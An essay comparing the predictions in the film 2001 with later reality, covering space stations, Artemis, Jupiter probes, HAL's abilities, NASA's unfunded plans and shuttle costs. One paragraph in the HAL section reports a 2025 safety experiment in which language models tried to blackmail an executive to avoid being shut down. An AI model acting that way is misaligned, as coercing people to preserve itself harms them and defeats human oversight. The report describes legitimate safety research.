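The film was wrong mainly about who would fly and how often. Its Orion spaceplane is an airliner with a stewardess, run by Pan Am, which went bankrupt in 1991. In the book, it launches along a rail on the back of a reusable first stage. The space shuttle took off vertically, belonged to the government and flew only a few times a year. People can now buy a flight to orbit on a SpaceX capsule, but a seat costs tens of millions of dollars, and no spaceplane carries passengers there.

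The space station is the clearest example of something the film predicted correctly but made too large. By 2001 people of several nationalities were living permanently in orbit, as they do in the film. But the film's station is a wheel with a Hilton hotel and a Howard Johnson's restaurant, and it is almost three times as wide as the International Space Station. Most of the International Space Station's width is solar panels and the frame that holds them. Tiangong is smaller still, with three main modules, each less than 18 metres long.

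### Gravity from a spinning wheel

People float in a real station because they and it are falling around the Earth together. The film's station spins instead. A person inside the rim would move off in a straight line if the floor were not in the way, and the floor's constant push towards the centre feels like weight. Its strength is

a = ω²r

where *a* is the acceleration at the floor, *r* is the distance from the centre, and *ω* is the rate of spin in radians per second (a full turn is 2π radians).

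MGM gives the wheel's diameter as 1,000 feet, although one of its captions misprints this as 100. The radius is therefore about 152 metres. Popular Science and MGM both say that people at the rim have their normal weight, which means an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The required spin is

ω = √(a/r) = √(9.8/152) ≈ 0.254 radians per second

One turn takes 2π/0.254, or about 25 seconds, so the wheel has to turn about 2.4 times a minute. Every part turns at the same rate, so a person halfway along a spoke would weigh half as much as at the rim, and a person at the centre would float. If the wheel turned only once a minute, the gravity at the rim would fall to about a sixth of Earth's, roughly the same as on the Moon.

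Small wheels work less well for producing artificial gravity. Discovery's crew live in a spinning drum that Ordway and Lange designed to produce 0.3 of Earth's gravity. Jackson and colleagues say that it should have been 300 feet across, which was too big for a film set, so a British aircraft company built one 38 feet across for $750,000. To produce the same gravity, the 38-foot drum would have to turn once every nine seconds. Gravity would be almost 30% weaker at an astronaut's head than at his feet, because his head would be closer to the centre, and turning his head quickly would probably make him dizzy.

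Spinning a station to create artificial gravity is physically sound, but no crewed station has done it. In 1966 the crew of Gemini 11 tethered their capsule to an empty rocket stage and set the pair slowly turning, which produced a very slight pull. Since then, space agencies have preferred weightlessness, and crews exercise to protect their muscles and bones. Jackson and colleagues attribute this preference to the usefulness of weightlessness for research and to the extra strength a spinning station needs, which makes it heavier and costs more to launch. They add that studies on the International Space Station have found limits to what exercise can do, so the designers may have been right that very long voyages will need artificial gravity.

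### The Moon base

The film's Moon colony, in the crater Clavius, has an underground port and regular ferries from the station. Popular Science said that children had been born there and had never lived anywhere else. NASA's *50 Years Ago* (2018) notes that when the film premiered, no American had yet flown in an Apollo capsule, and it was far from certain that anyone would reach the Moon by 1970.

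In 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon and back on NASA's Artemis II mission, without landing. They were the first people to leave Earth orbit since 1972, so the statement in many older reviews of the film that nobody has done so since then is out of date. NASA has released more than 12,000 photographs from the flight, according to a Ukrainian news report, Новини.LIVE's *Коли астронавти NASA повернуться на Місяць*.

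On 23 October, NASA (2026) set out its plan for Artemis III to take four astronauts into Earth orbit for about 14 days in 2027. Their Orion capsule (which shares its name with the film's spaceplane) will dock first with a test version of Blue Origin's Blue Moon lander and then with a test version of SpaceX's Starship. NASA has not yet announced a firm launch date, according to *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026).

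Artemis IV is then supposed to land people near the lunar south pole in 2028. NASA is paying for both landers so that it doesn't depend on either one. Starship would refuel in Earth orbit, meet Orion there and carry it towards the Moon. Blue Moon would travel separately and meet Orion near the Moon. For the first moonwalks, NASA and its supplier Axiom Space are also developing a suit that weighs about half as much as the main one.

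NASA says that an "enduring human presence" will follow. This is a plan, as Kennedy's was, and it depends on continued funding and on two landers that have not yet carried anyone. Even if Artemis IV flies on time, it will put a few people on the Moon for a short visit 27 years after the film's date for a settled colony. China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030. Clarke's forecast of tickets to the Moon by 2001 has still not come true, 25 years after that date.

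### Jupiter with and without a crew

Discovery is 700 feet long, and a long boom separates the crew from its nuclear engine to reduce their exposure to radiation. Jackson and colleagues describe the engine as a gas-core reactor, in which uranium gets so hot that it becomes a gas. Its heat radiates into hydrogen, which leaves through the nozzle and pushes the ship forward. The hydrogen can get hotter than in a solid-fuel reactor, whose parts would melt, so each kilogram gives more thrust.

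Nobody has built such an engine. NASA tested solid-core nuclear rockets on the ground, but the programme ended in 1972 and none has flown. Discovery, as shown on screen, would also have overheated. A vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so the ship would have needed huge, wing-like radiator panels. Ordway and Lange knew this, and the modelmakers built some, but Kubrick left them off because he thought the ship looked better without them.

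Machines went to Jupiter instead, and they started early:

- **Pioneer 10 and 11** flew past in 1973 and 1974. Pioneer 10 met radiation hundreds of times stronger than a person could survive.
- **Voyager 1 and 2** flew past in 1979 and found active volcanoes on the moon Io.
- **Galileo** went into orbit in December 1995, dropped a probe into the atmosphere, and found strong evidence of an ocean under the ice of the moon Europa. It was still there in 2001.
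- **Juno** arrived in July 2016 and has mapped the planet's gravity and magnetic field from an orbit over the poles.
- **Europa Clipper**, which NASA launched in October 2024, is due in April 2030 and will fly past Europa dozens of times.
- **JUICE**, which the European Space Agency launched in April 2023, is due in July 2031 and will end its mission in orbit around the moon Ganymede.

By 2001 we knew far more about Jupiter than anyone had in 1968, without risking a life. The probes also show how hard the film's journey would have been. The film's ship, Discovery, reaches Jupiter in nine months, while Voyager 1 took 18 months and did not have to stop. Galileo took six years because its rocket was too weak for a direct route, so it had to gain speed by passing Venus once and Earth twice. A crewed ship would have to be much heavier and carry enough fuel to slow down and come home. Clarke told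 Popular Science that space was a "benign environment" whose hazards people probably overstated, but Pioneer 10's measurements five years later made this look much too optimistic about Jupiter.

The plot depends on a fault in the unit that keeps Discovery's antenna pointed at the Earth. Jackson and colleagues object that no designer would let one failure cut off a crewed ship. They also note that Galileo's main antenna did fail. It never opened fully, so engineers had to rewrite the probe's software and send the data through a much smaller antenna.

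Three of Discovery's crew make the journey in hibernation to save food and air. A specialist in hibernation at New York University helped design their chilled cabinets, and MGM's publicity promised that people with incurable diseases would hibernate until doctors found a cure. The nearest thing today is a hospital treatment that cools some patients by a few degrees for about a day, usually after their hearts have stopped. No one has needed hibernation for a trip of nine months, either. The cosmonaut Valeri Polyakov spent more than 14 months on the Mir station without it in 1994 and 1995.

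In *Learning about the Future from 2001*, the software designer Stephen Wolfram (2018) thinks that people could probably have travelled routinely to the Moon by 2001, and got as far as Jupiter, if governments had considered it important enough. This is plausible for the Moon, since Apollo had shown that the main steps worked, but it is a much bolder claim for Jupiter, because the engine did not exist and money alone might not have produced one in time.

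### Where HAL came from

According to MGM, HAL can reproduce "most of the activities of the human brain" far faster and more reliably. That is close to human-level AI, except for work that needs hands. HAL becomes operational in January 1992 in the film and in January 1997 in Clarke's novel.

Wolfram traces the details of HAL to IBM, which was working on speech recognition, image recognition and computer chess. But IBM took care never to describe its computers as intelligent, so it can't have been the source of HAL's personality. In 1966 Kubrick asked a colleague whether IBM knew that one of the story's main themes was "a psychotic computer". He learned that IBM would not mind as long as nobody connected its name with the failure.

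Marvin Minsky was the film's best-known adviser on AI, but accounts of his influence differ. David Stork, a specialist in computer vision who later interviewed him, writes that only Kubrick and Clarke did more to shape the film's vision of computing. Minsky describes a smaller role in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. He says Kubrick first came to find out about computer graphics, and decided after visiting several laboratories that artists could do better by hand. They talked a good deal, but Kubrick told him little about the story. Wolfram says Kubrick asked Minsky about graphics, robots and the sound of computer voices, but apparently not about AI itself.

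MGM's publicity book justifies the film's talking computers by saying that leading specialists in the United States and England had assured Kubrick that computers would talk by 2001. This fits Minsky's recollection that he promised Kubrick clear speech but little understanding. If that was the advice, it was accurate, and Kubrick and Clarke added the understanding.

Kubrick also consulted I. J. Good, who in 1970 forecast a range of dates for an ultraintelligent machine that includes both of HAL's birthdays. Most of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 survey expected a much longer wait. Yee (1997), in *HAL's Legacy*, argues that the film's mistakes about AI reflect the field's failed predictions more than Clarke and Kubrick's own. Michie's survey suggests that the mistakes reflect the predictions of the field's more optimistic members.

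### The verdict of 1997

Yee was reviewing *HAL's Legacy: 2001's Computer as Dream and Reality*, which Stork edited to mark HAL's birthday in the novel. Its sixteen chapters, by AI researchers and others, examine how close computers had come to each of HAL's abilities. Wolfram attended a party for the same birthday in Urbana, Illinois, where HAL was supposedly built, and was struck by how low expectations had become. Almost nobody wanted to mention general AI, probably for fear of seeming odd.

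*Review of HAL's Legacy* (Hubbard, 1997) reports that the book found many of HAL's skills within reach in narrow areas, but nothing like HAL as a whole. About 10% of American emergency-room doctors were already dictating reports to speech recognition programs. Minsky complained that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", and that its move to specialised systems had set it back.

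The contributors disagreed about how to make progress. Douglas Lenat was building a large store of common-sense knowledge for a program called CYC. Researchers at MIT were developing a humanoid robot, Cog, that would learn as a child does, by handling objects. Roger Schank thought that programs with expert knowledge of one subject could already hold conversations like HAL's, partly by drawing on stored stories. The systems that can now do most of what HAL did came from a different approach, which was to train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and images.

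### HAL's abilities one by one

The dates in this table are approximate, because each ability improved gradually.

| What HAL does | When machines could do it | Compared with 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Beats an astronaut at chess | 1967 | 34 years early |
| Speaks clearly | 1990s | On time |
| Holds an open conversation aloud | 2024 | 23 years late |
| Reads lips | 2016 | 15 years late |
| Recognises a face | 2014 | 13 years late |
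| Discusses a drawing | 2023 | 22 years late |
| Reads emotion | Partly, from the 1990s | Not yet reliable |
| Runs a crewed ship | Parts of the job, from the 1980s | Not yet met |

In the film, HAL beats the astronaut Frank Poole at chess, but Poole plays like an ordinary amateur. The program Mac Hack could beat amateurs in 1967, a year before the film came out. Beating the world champion was much harder, and Deep Blue did it in 1997, four years before the film is set.

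**Conversation.** Computers could speak clearly long before they could converse. A computer at Bell Labs sang "Daisy Bell" in 1961, and HAL sings the same song as the surviving astronaut disconnects it. In 1997 computer speech still lacked natural rhythm and intonation, but the main problem was that computers did not understand what they were saying. As late as 2017, WHYY's *‘2001’ came and went, but the movie’s ideas still resonate* said that a few seconds with Siri or Alexa proved how far they were from thinking. In 2024 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that could talk about almost anything, reply about as quickly as a person and cope with interruptions. In the typed experiments of 2025 and 2026, interrogators often took language models for people, which leaves little doubt that computers can now hold a conversation.

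**Lip-reading.** HAL discovers the astronauts' plan by watching their lips through the window of a soundproof pod. Stork reported in 1997 that adding a view of the speaker's lips could cut a speech recogniser's errors by 10 to 50%, though this fell far short of reading lips without sound. In 2016 researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind trained a neural network on thousands of hours of BBC television. In a test without sound, it got about 47% of words right, compared with about 12% for a professional lip-reader. Later programs do much better. HAL still had a harder task, because it saw the men partly from the side and had never prepared for that view.

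HAL looks at one of Dave Bowman's sketches, names the sleeping colleague it shows, and tells Bowman that his drawing has improved. In *HAL's Legacy*, published in 1997, Azriel Rosenfeld predicted that computers would reliably recognise a wide variety of objects by 2001. Wolfram dates the breakthrough to 2012, about eleven years later, when a neural network did surprisingly well on a standard image test. In 2014 a Facebook program matched photographs of faces almost as accurately as people do. Discussing a sketch took longer because it requires both vision and language. The first widely used models to combine them well appeared in 2023.

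**Emotion.** HAL tells Bowman that it can see he is upset. Rosenfeld wrote in 1997 that computers could already recognise six expressions, including fear, anger and happiness. But an expression is an unreliable sign of what someone feels. People often scowl when they are concentrating, and angry people often don't scowl. In 2025 psychologists in Switzerland gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. Those tests describe situations in words, so they measure knowledge about emotions more than the ability to see that a particular person is upset. The film leaves open whether HAL has feelings of its own.

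**Running a ship.** Five computers flew the shuttle through much of each mission, running software written in a language called HAL/S. In May 1999 a NASA program, Remote Agent, took control of the Deep Space 1 probe, made its own plans and diagnosed faults that engineers had simulated. In December 2025 engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to plan two drives of more than 200 metres each for the Perseverance rover on Mars. They checked the commands in a simulation before sending them.

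These are real parts of HAL's job, but no space agency has let one AI system manage a crewed ship for months. The main obstacle is reliability. HAL boasts that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake. Wolfram notes that this claim could almost have come from IBM's advertising, at a time when few people understood that all large programs contain bugs. Nobody would say that about a present-day language model, which can answer a hard question correctly and then get an easy one wrong. Jackson and colleagues add that a real ship would need independent backups for its computer, and that the astronauts' plan to disconnect HAL makes sense only if Discovery has them.

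HAL's attack on the crew to avoid being disconnected also has a parallel in laboratory tests. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which language models controlled a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the models down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, so these figures don't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

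The film's computer has turned out much closer to reality than its Moon colony or Jupiter ship, although Lightman thought the computer was the doubtful part of the forecast.

### Picturephones, newspads and pocket computers

On the station, a scientist calls his daughter from a video telephone booth and pays $1.70, about $12 in 2018 money by Wolfram's estimate. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had challenged Minsky's vague forecasts in 1961, helped design the booth. AT&T was developing a real Picturephone at the time, but few people wanted one. Video calls became common only after about 2005, when people could make them over the internet at no extra cost. By then mobile phones were replacing phone booths, so there was never much demand for public video booths.

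The film shows flat screens everywhere, and passengers watch television on screens in the seat backs. But each screen has a single purpose, and there are no on-screen windows, mice or touchscreens, although engineers had already invented the mouse and the touchscreen. The astronauts write with pens on clipboards. They read the news over breakfast on a flat "newspad", which looks so much like a tablet computer that Samsung used a picture of the scene in 2011 to dispute Apple's claim to the design.

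In MGM's publicity book, Clarke predicted an "Electronic Library" that would let anyone who dialled the right numbers see any document on a screen and keep a copy. The web had begun to do this by 2001, though most of its data travels through cables, not by satellite as he expected. He also expected that people would work from home by video and that computers would take over office work. He was wrong that printed newspapers would disappear by the start of the 21st century. His predictions about daily life were even less accurate, and included whale ranching, synthetic tea, the decline of cities, and a scientific kind of sleep that would leave people rested after two or three hours. MGM also promised businessmen a six-day weekend in one of its headlines.

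The film's biggest omission is small, cheap electronics. None of the characters has a personal computer or a mobile phone, and a photographer on the Moon appears to wind on the film in his camera after each shot. HAL is so large that Bowman floats inside it to disconnect it. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that computing from the 1960s could have moved towards huge central machines, such as HAL, or towards many small ones, such as the networked laptops on the International Space Station.

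The first path has since returned with AI, because the most capable models run in data centres far larger than HAL, and people reach them from their phones. A single copy of a model needs much less room. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, fits in the memory of a few servers in one cabinet. Discovery would have to carry that cabinet, because a crew near Jupiter would wait more than an hour for an answer from a data centre on Earth.

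## NASA's plans for stations, a Moon base and Mars, and why they were not carried out

The film's sequence of a winged ferry, a space station, a Moon base and a voyage to the planets was already familiar in 1968. Wernher von Braun had described most of it to American readers in the early 1950s, NASA adopted much of it in 1959, and a White House committee set out dates and costs for it in 1969. NASA built only the ferry and, decades later, a station with international partners.

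### Von Braun's sequence

Von Braun set out his plan in *Collier's* magazine between 1952 and 1954. The first issue in the series, in March 1952, was titled "Man Will Conquer Space Soon". According to the chronology on Apollo Explorer, that issue published papers from a symposium held at New York's Hayden Planetarium the previous October.

Each step in von Braun's plan depended on the one before. Reusable winged rockets would carry parts and people into orbit, where crews would assemble a large wheel-shaped station. The station would then serve as a base for building ships to go to the Moon. A ship that starts from orbit is already moving at about 7 km per second, so it needs much less fuel than one leaving the ground, and it doesn't have to be streamlined. But building ships in orbit requires many supply flights. Von Braun estimated that preparing the first lunar voyage would take 364 launches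 in less than a year, or about one a day, according to a 2007 commentary on Project Syndicate.

He expected the station within 10 or 15 years, by 1967 at the latest, and people on the Moon within 25 years, by 1977. He was far more cautious about Mars, and wrote in 1954 that people would not be ready to go for a century or more.

Apollo reached the Moon eight years before his date by skipping most of the sequence. A single large rocket, the Saturn V, carried everything needed for one trip, without a ferry or a station. This was quicker, but it left nothing in orbit for later expeditions to use.

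### The 1959 plan

NASA's long-range plan of December 1959 (NASA, 1959) listed target dates for the next decade. Several of the early ones were met or nearly met. NASA aimed to fly an astronaut on a suborbital flight in 1960 (Alan Shepard flew in May 1961), to complete its first crewed spaceflights in 1961 or 1962 (John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962), and to launch a probe towards Venus or Mars in 1962 (Mariner 2 left for Venus that August). For 1965 to 1967, it scheduled the first launch in a programme leading to a crewed flight around the Moon and a permanent space station.

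NASA scheduled a crewed flight to the Moon for "beyond 1970", but Apollo 8 carried three people around the Moon in December 1968. The planners had assumed a steadily growing budget and noted that more money would speed up the work. Kennedy then asked for more money, and Congress provided it.

### The 1969 options

Early in 1969 President Richard Nixon asked a Space Task Group, chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew, what should follow Apollo. The group finished that September, eight weeks after the first Moon landing. NASA's *Report of the Space Task Group, 1969* (1969) proposed saving money by using a few standard parts for many purposes. A station module for 6 to 12 people could orbit the Earth or the Moon, join with others to make a base for 50 to 100, or serve as the living quarters of a Mars ship. A reusable shuttle would bring people and supplies from the ground, and a nuclear-powered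 stage would carry them between orbits.

| Programme | Main steps | First crewed launch to Mars | NASA's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible | All of them, limited only by technology | 1981 | More than the group thought NASA could get |
| Option I | 50-person station, lunar station and Moon base | Mid-1980s | From $4 billion to $8–10 billion in 1980 |
| Option II | Shuttle and station in 1977 | 1986 | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s |
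| Option III | Shuttle and station in 1977 | Left open | $5.7 billion in 1976 |
| Low budget | Probes only, after the remaining Apollo flights | None | $2–3 billion |

Time's *The Price of Mars* gave 1983 as the earliest date for a Mars mission under the most expensive of the three options. The group recommended only that the country adopt a Mars landing before the end of the century as a long-range goal.

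The options described what NASA could do if it received enough money, which Congress never provided. The group acknowledged that it had not tried to rank space against health, education or cities, which many people considered better uses of the money.

### The budget after 1966

NASA's budget had been shrinking for three years by the time the group met. These shares come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*.

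| Year | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.2% |
| 1964 | 3.5% |
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1968 | 2.7% |
| 1970 | 1.9% |
| 1972 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 1.0% |

According to The Planetary Society's *NASA Budget*, the figure for 2026 is 0.36%.

NASA's larger plans needed the Saturn V rocket, but on 1 August 1968 the agency's head, James Webb, refused to pay for parts for any beyond the fifteen already on order. This effectively closed the production line, and as NASA notes, it happened before anyone had flown on the rocket. In early 1970 the agency dropped Apollo 20 for lack of money, and further cuts that September led it to cancel Apollo 18 and 19, according to *Moonport*, a history of the launch site.

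In March 1970, Nixon's *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program* (1970) called for new goals that made sense for the seventies. Nixon wanted space to become "a normal and regular part of our national life" and to compete with other programmes for money. *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2018) treats this statement as the point at which space lost its special priority. Competing for money every year was bad for a plan like von Braun's, in which the early steps are fully useful only if somebody funds the later ones.

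NASA's *President Nixon's 1972 Announcement on the Space Shuttle* (1972) records that Nixon approved the shuttle on 5 January 1972. He did not approve the station it was supposed to serve. By 1975 NASA's budget was about $2.2 billion in 1969 prices, near the bottom of the range at which the Space Task Group thought crewed flight would have to stop. The group had warned that a very small crewed programme would waste skilled staff and raise the cost of each mission, and the shuttle soon had this problem.

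### The shuttle as a forecast

NASA made unusually precise forecasts for the shuttle. Its February 1972 fact sheet, *Space Shuttle*, predicted 30 to 40 flights a year. To test whether the shuttle made economic sense, NASA also used a schedule of about 500 flights from 1979 to 1990, which it described as conservative, though not as a plan. In Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), the policy analyst Roger Pielke says NASA was promising 48 flights a year in the early 1970s.

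Pielke (2011) calculated in *Space Shuttle Costs* that from 1971 to 2010 the government spent more than $192 billion, in 2010 prices, on 131 shuttle flights. Four more flights in the programme's final months, one of them in the 2010 budget year, brought the total to 135.

| | Forecast in February 1972 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of regular service | Before 1980 | November 1982, after four test flights |
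| Flights a year | 30 to 40 | Between four and five on average; nine in 1985, the busiest year |
| Flights by the end of 1990 | About 500 | 38 |
| Cost of a launch, in 2010 prices | $44–58 million with solid-fuel boosters | About $1.2 billion, averaged over 1982 to 2010 |

The last row is a little unfair to NASA, because NASA's figure left out development costs. NASA expected to spend $7.0 billion on developing the shuttle and buying the first fleet, and $5.8 billion on launching the 500 missions. The total of $12.8 billion is about $26 million a flight, or roughly $113 million in 2010 prices. Pielke's figure for the whole programme is about $1.5 billion a flight, thirteen times as much.

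NASA expected most of the shuttle's savings to come from cheaper satellites. It forecast savings of $7.2 billion on satellites, because astronauts could repair them or bring them home, and $5.2 billion on launches. The launch savings alone would not have covered the $8.3 billion NASA had to invest. Crews did repair a few satellites, including the Hubble Space Telescope, but this never became routine.

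### Dividing fixed costs by few flights

Most of the shuttle's yearly cost went on staff and facilities that NASA had to keep whether or not it flew. If *F* is this fixed cost, *n* is the number of flights in a year, and *m* is the extra cost of one more flight, the average cost of a flight is

c = F/n + m

GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993), from the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, gives an average of $413.5 million and an extra cost of $44.4 million. Both are NASA's estimates for 1993, and they leave out development and upgrades. If NASA flew eight times that year, the fixed cost was

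F = 8 × (413.5 − 44.4) ≈ $2,950 million

| Flights in the year | Average cost of each |
|---|---|
| 4 | $783 million |
| 8 | $414 million |
| 24 | $167 million |
| 48 | $106 million |

Cutting the number of flights from eight to four nearly doubles the price of each. The last two rows understate the price of a flight, because NASA would have needed many more staff to prepare 24 or 48 flights.

In 2010 prices, each additional shuttle flight cost about $63 million, not far above the $44–58 million that NASA had forecast for a launch. NASA's forecast was fair by this narrow measure, but the agency had badly overestimated how many flights would share the fixed costs. When GAO recommended charging the planned space station a share of those costs, NASA refused.

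Twenty years earlier, GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) had already noted that the number of flights might be more uncertain than the cost of the hardware. NASA had just raised its forecast from 581 flights to 779, and its estimate of the savings from $5.2 billion to $16 billion.

GAO also questioned NASA's assumption that it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. Experience with airliners suggested one or two losses in 581 flights, while experience with the F-111 military jet suggested about twelve, or one in 48. GAO stressed that neither type of aircraft was closely comparable to the shuttle. NASA eventually lost two orbiters in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and fourteen people died. The loss rate was about one in 68 flights, much closer to the F-111 estimate than to the airliner estimate.

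The slow preparation between flights was less of a surprise. *The Space Shuttle Decision* quotes a talk from an October 1969 symposium that listed low-cost maintenance and a heat shield needing "minimal refurbishment" among the main technical problems. Yet the book gives a 1969 cost target of only $1 million to $2.5 million a flight. Each orbiter ended up with more than 20,000 heat-resistant tiles, which technicians had to inspect after every flight.

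Pielke and a colleague, Rad Byerly, made a much better forecast in 1992 by extrapolating from eight years of shuttle flights. They predicted an average cost of about $800 million a flight for 1991 to 2010, and the actual average was about $1 billion. But even they overestimated the number of flights, predicting eight a year when the average was 4.7.

### Colonies, scenarios and new dates for Mars

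In 1974, while NASA was developing the shuttle, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in *Physics Today* that people could live permanently in rotating cylinders in space, built mostly from material mined on the Moon. He gave 1988 as the earliest date for a settlement of 10,000 people and 2008 for one that might hold millions. He thought the first would cost about $31 billion, roughly as much as Apollo. Settlers would later earn money by building satellites that sent solar power to Earth.

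O'Neill's dates were for what a determined effort could achieve, but nobody made that effort. In *Reaching for the High Frontier*, Michaud (1986) judged that O'Neill's campaign had effectively ended around 1980. The first settlement has still not been built, 38 years after the earliest date O'Neill gave for it.

The Hudson Institute wrote scenarios for NASA instead of forecasts. *Space Ventures and Society* (Brown, 1985) revised a study that William Brown and Herman Kahn published in 1977. Its narrator is a historian in 2076 looking back at several possible pasts. In the optimistic one, space factories, a lunar programme and the first tourists appear between 1976 and 2000. In the pessimistic ones, people come to value safety and a simpler life above new technology. Brown considered a moderate scenario the most likely. His scenarios differ mainly in public values and less in engineering. He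 thought history alone justified optimism only if space brought its investors wealth, knowledge or power.

*Visions of Spaceflight* (2020) describes American planning for missions to the Moon and Mars as nearly dormant from the early 1970s until the 1980s, when it revived first outside NASA, at conferences called The Case for Mars. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan approved a space station. NASA's head, James Beggs, said that from the early 1990s there would always be Americans living and working in space, which came true in November 2000, about seven years late. The astronaut Joseph Allen also said in 1984 that it seemed safe to expect large numbers of people to be travelling into space within thirty years, but by 2014 only a few hundred people had ever been there.

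In 1986 the National Commission on Space proposed exploring and settling the solar system. Its chairman was Thomas Paine, who had run NASA during Apollo 11, and O'Neill was a member. The commission wanted people back on the Moon by 2005 and on Mars by 2015, with launch prices down to $200 a pound by 2000. None of this has happened. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush set a goal of reaching Mars by 2019, but Congress would not pay for it. The proposed wait for a Mars landing had grown from as little as 12 years in 1969 to 29 years in 1990.

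### Four explanations

The loss of a political motive best explains the timing. The Space Task Group wrote that the United States had won the race with the Soviet Union for the time being, and that the public no longer felt the frustration over Soviet successes that had helped to launch Apollo. But the cuts began in 1967, before the Moon landing, so winning the race cannot have started them. By then NASA had finished much of the expensive construction for Apollo, and the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for money.

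From 1976 to 2025, NASA received about $1.3 trillion in 2025 prices, several times the cost of Apollo. Crewed flight now gets about half of the agency's budget. Governments funded crewed flight throughout those fifty years, but at a steady rate that mostly kept the shuttle and the station running and left little for a next step.

**Launch costs** made each further step harder. Flying fully loaded at its average pace, the shuttle could have lifted about 130 tonnes a year. A Mars expedition requiring 1,000 tonnes in orbit would have needed more than seven years of shuttle flights, at a cost of about $50 billion. Cheap launches would not have been enough, because the cargo was expensive too. In NASA's 1972 estimates, satellites and other cargo made up about four-fifths of the cost of the 500 shuttle missions, excluding the investment in the shuttle itself.

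**Biology and engineering** were serious obstacles to a Mars landing in the 1980s. Portree's history for NASA, which covers fifty Mars studies, discusses the problems of keeping a crew healthy, sane and supplied for many months. The Space Task Group expected a trip of 500 to 600 days when nobody had spent more than 14 days in space, and by 1981 the record was still only 185 days. Radiation is still a problem. Measurements by the Curiosity rover on its way to Mars suggest that the round trip would expose an astronaut to about 0.66 sieverts, slightly more than NASA now allows in a whole career. Landing is also difficult, because the air on Mars is too thin to slow a heavy craft well. The heaviest rover so far weighed about a tonne, and a lander for people would probably weigh at least twenty. These problems do not explain the lack of a Moon base, since the Moon is only three days away and a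 sick crew could come home.

Robots removed many of the reasons for sending people. The Project Syndicate commentary recounts that von Braun thought astronauts would have to visit a space telescope to change its film, and that Clarke expected them to maintain communication satellites. Military planners wanted soldiers aboard reconnaissance stations. Electronic cameras and integrated circuits made all these crews unnecessary. Improvements in computing therefore made Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of computer uses look good and helped make their forecasts of crewed spaceflight look bad. But robots did not replace astronauts as a source of national prestige, and no president chose the Space Task Group's option of flying only probes.

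Nobody can rerun the 1970s with a bigger budget, so any verdict on what was feasible is partly guesswork.

| Proposal | Could it have been done on time? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent station for 6 to 12 people by 1977 | Probably, but NASA lacked the money | Three crews lived on NASA's Skylab in 1973 and 1974, one of them for 84 days |
| Small Moon base by the mid-1980s | Probably, but nobody funded it | Apollo had shown that the transport worked |
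| Shuttle flights 30 to 40 times a year | No, although NASA had funding for the shuttle | The fleet never exceeded nine |
| Mars landing in the early 1980s | Very unlikely at any acceptable risk | No crew had flown for even half the time required |
| O'Neill's first settlement by 1988 | No | Nobody had mined the Moon or kept people alive in a sealed ecosystem |

The last problem is harder than O'Neill supposed. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona. Over sixteen months the oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in.

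### Reusable rockets since 2015

Before companies began reusing rockets, a typical launch to low Earth orbit cost about $80 million, or $13,000 a kilogram, according to The Space Review. Propellant and launch operations made up only about a tenth of the cost, and most of the rest paid for a vehicle that flew once. The shuttle was reusable but cost about $50,000 a kilogram even with a full load.

SpaceX, a private company, first landed the booster of its Falcon 9 rocket after an orbital launch in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017. Some boosters have since flown more than thirty times, though the upper stage is still thrown away. A launch sells for about $70 million and can carry about 17 tonnes when the booster returns, or roughly $4,000 a kilogram. That is less than a third of the older price and less than a tenth of the shuttle's, but several times the commission's target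 for 2000.

Falcon 9 made more than 150 flights in 2025, more than the shuttle made in thirty years. Its fixed costs are spread over many launches, as NASA promised in 1972 that the shuttle's would be. The shuttle never had a customer that needed so many flights, whereas most of Falcon 9's cargo is SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, which earn money by providing internet access.

SpaceX has designed both stages of its much larger Starship to be reusable. If Starship flights become as routine as Falcon 9's, they could cut the price of launches much further and make the hundreds of supply flights that von Braun planned affordable. So far, cheaper launches have mainly put more machines into orbit.

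## The 1980s: Japan's Fifth Generation project and forecasts from computing power

NASA's plans of 1969 failed mainly for lack of money, but in the early 1980s AI researchers had more money than they could easily use. In *The Dark Ages of AI*, a panel transcript (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Roger Schank of Yale recalled an official from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, complaining that there were too few researchers to spend his research money. The AI plans of the 1980s are a useful comparison with the space plans because the AI plans were funded.

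### Expert systems

Most of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules capturing what a specialist knows. Each rule has a condition and an action, such as "if the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller". The program finds a rule whose condition fits the facts it has, carries out the action, adds the result to the facts, and repeats this until no rule applies.

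The best-known example was R1, later renamed XCON, which checked orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer. DEC's customers chose from a wide range of parts, and some ordered incompatible parts or forgot essential ones. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that DEC's technical editors could not check the orders fast enough, and that many attempts to automate the job had failed. R1 took a customer's order and produced a set of diagrams for the finished computer. McDermott (1980) explains in *R1* that the program used its knowledge to build a single acceptable arrangement, rather than trying several until one worked.

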